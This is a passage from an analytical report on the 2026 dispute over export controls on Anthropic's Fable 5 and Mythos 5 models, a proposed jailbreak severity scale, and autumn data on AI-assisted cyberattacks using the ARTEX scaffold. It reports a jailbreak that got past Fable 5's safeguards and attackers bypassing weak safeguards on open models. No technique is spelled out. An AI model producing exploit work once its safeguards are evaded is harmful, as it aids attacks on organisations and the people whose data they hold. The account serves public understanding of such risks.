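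Anthropic argued that the weakness was minor because other models could do the same work. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. If so, a jailbroken Fable 5 gave an attacker nothing new. But the safeguards had still failed to stop something they were designed to stop, which gave David Sacks grounds to accuse the company of playing down the problem.

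The two sides seem to have disagreed about what counts as a serious failure, and there was no agreed measure. Anthropic afterwards proposed one, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
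- how easily somebody could learn the technique

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on at least the first. The proposal would help in future disputes, but Anthropic has just lost its main product to a government order and has an obvious interest in a scale that makes its own case look mild.

The government first relaxed the order on Friday 26 June. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department sent a letter that day allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. A department spokesman, Benno Kass, said that officials had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". The government cleared Mythos 5 first even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. That makes sense if officials were worried mainly about who could use the model, as Anthropic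 had been in April.

Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. In a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him on "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who should not have them. The word "now" suggests that something had changed since 12 June, but his quoted remarks do not show how serious officials had considered the original weakness. On X, he wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

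Anthropic had made concessions by then. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the licence requirement was lifted in exchange for security commitments. Anthropic lists several, including early access to its strongest models for government testers, quick reports of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

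The episode suggests that Anthropic's publicity was not the only reason these models seemed dangerous. Officials were unlikely to be trying to help Anthropic with its marketing when they took a step that hurt an American company three days after a major launch. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Officials may have overreacted, as Anthropic thought, and they published no technical evidence that outsiders could judge.

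### The position in December 2026

Anthropic still restricts access to Mythos more than to Fable. In September it released Fable 5.1 to the public but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

That release renewed the argument about control, this time between governments. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give the model to Britain's AI Security Institute before launch, although comparable American organisations had access. It was reportedly the first major model released without the institute's early tests, and Anthropic did not explain why. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist. The institute had supplied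 some of the best independent evidence about Mythos Preview, so its exclusion made Anthropic's claims about the newer model harder to check at launch.

The current versions are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Fable 5.2 is available to paying subscribers and developers at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. That is about a third of the April price of Mythos Preview, which makes the earlier explanation that cost kept the model from wider release less relevant. Mythos 5.2 costs the same, but users have to apply for access, security teams through the Cyber Verification Program and biologists through a similar program for the life sciences.

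Anthropic no longer reserves these restrictions for its strongest model. On a security benchmark called CyScenarioBench, Anthropic reports 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, the restricted model of September. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public with safeguards, beat Mythos 5.1 with 67.6% when testers switched the safeguards off. The verification programme now also covers the stronger uses of Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Users apply to use certain skills instead of waiting for an invitation to use a certain model, which is closer to what OpenAI offered in the spring.

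On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Fable 5.2 stayed on sale. The pause applies the same condition to the company's next models that it set in April, although it had called its filters robust enough in June. Marcus could fit this into the pattern he describes of scare, hype and release, especially as Anthropic is preparing to sell shares. But the company gives up sales of its newest models during the pause. Anthropic will again judge for itself when the filters are good enough.

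## Attacks recorded since the announcement

Anthropic wrote in April that the consequences could be severe if skills like those of Mythos Preview spread to people who would misuse them. For about five months, public data showed no surge in attacks. Starting in September, government agencies and most of the security firms that Reuters surveyed reported one. British officials said the attackers were using cheap tools to exploit old weaknesses. None of these agencies or firms traced the surge to Mythos Preview.

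### Forecasts from the spring

Carlini and colleagues expected a turbulent transition before defenders gained the advantage. They gave no dates and did not say how many attacks would count as turbulence, so almost any increase in attacks would fit the forecast.

Alex Stamos expected ransomware gangs to have comparable bug-finding models in about six months, and David Sacks gave companies about as long to patch their old flaws. Both periods ended in early October. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. He said skilled people using AI were making large-scale exploitation more likely.

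Among the sceptics, David Lindner thought more discoveries would change nothing, and Marcus Hutchins expected ordinary criminals to keep stealing passwords. Hutchins was predicting how criminals would attack, so he could be right even if the number of attacks rose steeply.

### The reassessment in May

By 20 May many security practitioners thought governments had overreacted, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026). Officials in several countries had met with banks, and the White House was considering rules for new models. Isaac Evans, head of Semgrep, called Mythos Preview "a real technical advance" but said what was known about its use in practice did not justify the response. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official now at the security firm Halcyon, said most threats still did not rely on AI and ransomware attacks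 already took less than an hour.

This was a fair description of May, when few people had access to the model. But the same article reported that nine days earlier, Google had announced the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to find a previously unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit widely. The article also cited a researcher with early access to Mythos Preview, who said it needed less detailed instructions than older models, which made it easier for less skilled people to use.

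Anthony Grieco of Cisco told Reuters that organisations needed a good scaffold and plenty of computing power to get the most out of the model. Without them, he said, a user would be like a cyclist in a Formula One car. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected this barrier to fall "pretty quickly". By August, attackers were using a free, ready-made scaffold called ARTEX with other models.

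### Exploited flaws up to June

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities first known to have been exploited in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of new CVEs grew by 45%.

| Measure | Earlier | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exploited flaws per 100 new CVEs | 2.7 (late 2023, the peak) | 1.4 |
| Exploited by the day the CVE appeared | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% |
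| Median time from CVE to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |
| CVEs exploited within 31 days | 194 (2025) | About 200 |

Only the third row suggests that attackers were getting faster, and even that is uncertain. A jump in the number of new flaws lowers the median even if nobody works faster, because new flaws then make up a larger share of those attackers can choose from.

Garrity also checked 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. They had also exploited one of the 126 CVEs he traced to Anthropic's findings. The general rate would yield one or two, so attackers do not appear to favor or avoid flaws found by Claude.

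These figures are a poor test of Anthropic's warning, which was about attackers using AI themselves. People reported the 1,061 flaws mostly so that they could be fixed. If a criminal finds a flaw with AI and keeps it secret, it will not be on the list. More than half of the six months also came before the April announcement, and Garrity points out that evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw becomes public. He concluded that AI's abilities had been overhyped "relative to the evidence available today", a judgement that could change as more evidence appears, and that their effect had been "real but modest".

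The totals also vary by source. For the same half-year, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 239 exploited flaws, while the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed 82. Flashpoint found an 8% rise in disclosures of new vulnerabilities, whereas Garrity reported a 45% rise in CVEs. The gap between discovery and exploitation is therefore less certain than either company's figures suggest.

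### The rise in autumn

On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Six weeks later, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, but that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

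On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier reports, because statistics like Garrity's count exploited flaws rather than attacks. If attackers break into a thousand companies through a flaw that has already been counted, the total does not change.

Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October, which some in the industry were calling "Black October". Most reported large increases in breaches, many of them between 30% and 100%. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) has the results, including these:

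| Firm | What it counted | Change in October |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Regular customers' calls for response teams | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Three times October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than twice its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% on October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on October 2025 |
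| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on October 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents | Flat, but billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | Flat |

Kobie (2026) wrote in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that the survey showed breaches had doubled, but doubling is only the top of the range that Reuters gave. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 doubted that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. His firm had seen many more minor intrusions but no increase in severe ones, and he described the rise as part of a year-long upward trend.

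All these firms sell security services and gain business from a surge, which makes the flat figures from Sophos and Huntress more believable. The shortage of staff also distorts the counts. On 29 October, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. Victims it rejects will call other firms, so several firms may record requests for help with the same attack. A firm that counts only the cases it takes on undercounts attacks, because its total stops rising once its staff are fully booked.

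One of the American companies that had called Sygnia tried to pay a ransom, but the gang replied that it was too busy and asked the company to wait.

Mihoko Matsubara, chief cybersecurity strategist at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, told Reuters that attacks in Japan "have been skyrocketing" and that her co-workers had complained of exhaustion. The Claims Journal article gives no figures for Japan.

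Security firms count reported breaches, which can differ from the number of attacks. One break-in at a supplier can affect many customers, each of which may call a security firm. Customers sometimes call long after the break-in, so an October total can include attacks from September. The number of attacks may therefore have risen less than most of the firms' counts, though it very likely rose.

### ARTEX and the FBI's warnings

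The FBI issued an alert in November about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses a language model to run security tests on a network. Attackers had been misusing it since at least August. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) says it allowed people with very little technical skill to attack many targets at once. Attackers used it against South Korean financial institutions and took the personal data of about 67,000 people. In another case, they compromised a cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers.

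Some of these intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Kaiser had said in May that ransomware gangs without AI needed less than an hour, though the two times may not cover the same steps. The main change is probably the number of attacks one attacker can run, rather than the speed of each. A beginner with ARTEX can run many attacks at the same time, whereas an expert gang can attack only as many companies as it has people for.

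On 5 December the FBI extended its warning from ARTEX to AI tools in general. It said that attackers had been using them since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. The FBI did not name victims or culprits or announce any arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*), but it published 102 internet addresses linked to the activity (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, without giving a number. These statements are good evidence that such attacks are happening, but they don't show how common the attacks are.

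### How investigators know that AI was involved

Investigators can recognise a known tool such as ARTEX by the traces it leaves. They often cannot tell whether an attacker used a chatbot to write some code or find a flaw, so they probably miss many cases.

Better detection can also make AI-assisted attacks appear to increase when they have not. Suppose a country has 300 AI-assisted attacks a month, and investigators recognise 50 of them. After an alert describes the traces that AI leaves, they recognise 200. The recorded number has quadrupled, but the actual number is still 300. This could explain part of the rise that the NCSC saw. It cannot explain why most firms in the Reuters survey reported more breaches overall, because a breach counts whether or not anyone recognises that AI was used.

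Victims also have a reason to blame AI, since an attack by an advanced machine sounds harder to avoid than one through a system nobody had updated. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, and Canada's government said that AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure, as Kobie reported. Both statements may well be right, but they don't show how much difference AI made.

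Not all of the autumn's disruption came from attacks. Skinner writes that American officials attributed most of November's technology outages to technical faults. Johnson (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the rush to patch flaws found by AI appears to have caused some of them. In October, several European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in the programming language PHP.

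### Cheap models and old weaknesses

The NCSC officials wrote that attackers were combining tools like ARTEX with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to commercial models without permission. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also quotes the officials as saying that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attacks had instead become faster, more persistent and cheaper. So far they have also been noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the officials warned that later tools might be stealthier.

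Johnson reports a similar account from Eric Loui of CrowdStrike, who said his company was tracking dozens of groups that left more and more decisions to AI. Loui said even older open models, such as DeepSeek's, were good enough for many of these groups and had safeguards that were easy to overcome.

This supports Anthropic's general warning that hacking skills would spread to people who would misuse them. The timing also matches what Stamos and Sacks expected almost to the month. But Stamos had predicted that gangs would find flaws and weaponise them, while the NCSC found them using flaws defenders already knew about. Hutchins was closer on method, as criminals mostly kept to easy ways in and used AI to try far more of them. Lindner was right that unfixed flaws were the main problem, but that turned out to be a reason for alarm, because cheap automation makes a backlog of known flaws much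 more dangerous.

The same evidence supports critics who doubted that restricting one model would protect anyone for long. Attackers did not need Mythos Preview, and they would probably have had their cheap models and scaffolds even if Anthropic had never built it. ARTEX shows how hard it is to contain software once it is public. Its developer took it down in October, but copies and a paid version stayed in circulation, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet.

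Anthropic had promised a head start but not containment. That head start was of limited use against these attacks, because Project Glasswing was mainly looking for unknown flaws and the attackers were using known ones. A hospital that has not installed last year's update to a program is still exposed to the flaws that update fixed, even if Anthropic finds a new bug in the same program.

It is harder to judge whether withholding the model prevented something worse. In outside tests, Mythos Preview had its largest lead over other models in building exploits for well-defended software, and the autumn's reports contain little sign of attackers doing that on a large scale. They may have been unable to, because the best models were restricted or had filters, or they may have seen no need while so many easier targets remained. The attack records fit both explanations. If the second is right, attackers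 may turn to well-defended software once defenders have secured the easier targets.

Dave Chismon, one of the three NCSC officials, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the American National Security Agency, is more hopeful about the longer term. He compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush that makes such fires dangerous. Carlini and colleagues made a similar forecast in April. Eight months later, the figures have begun to show the damage but not the improvement expected to follow it.
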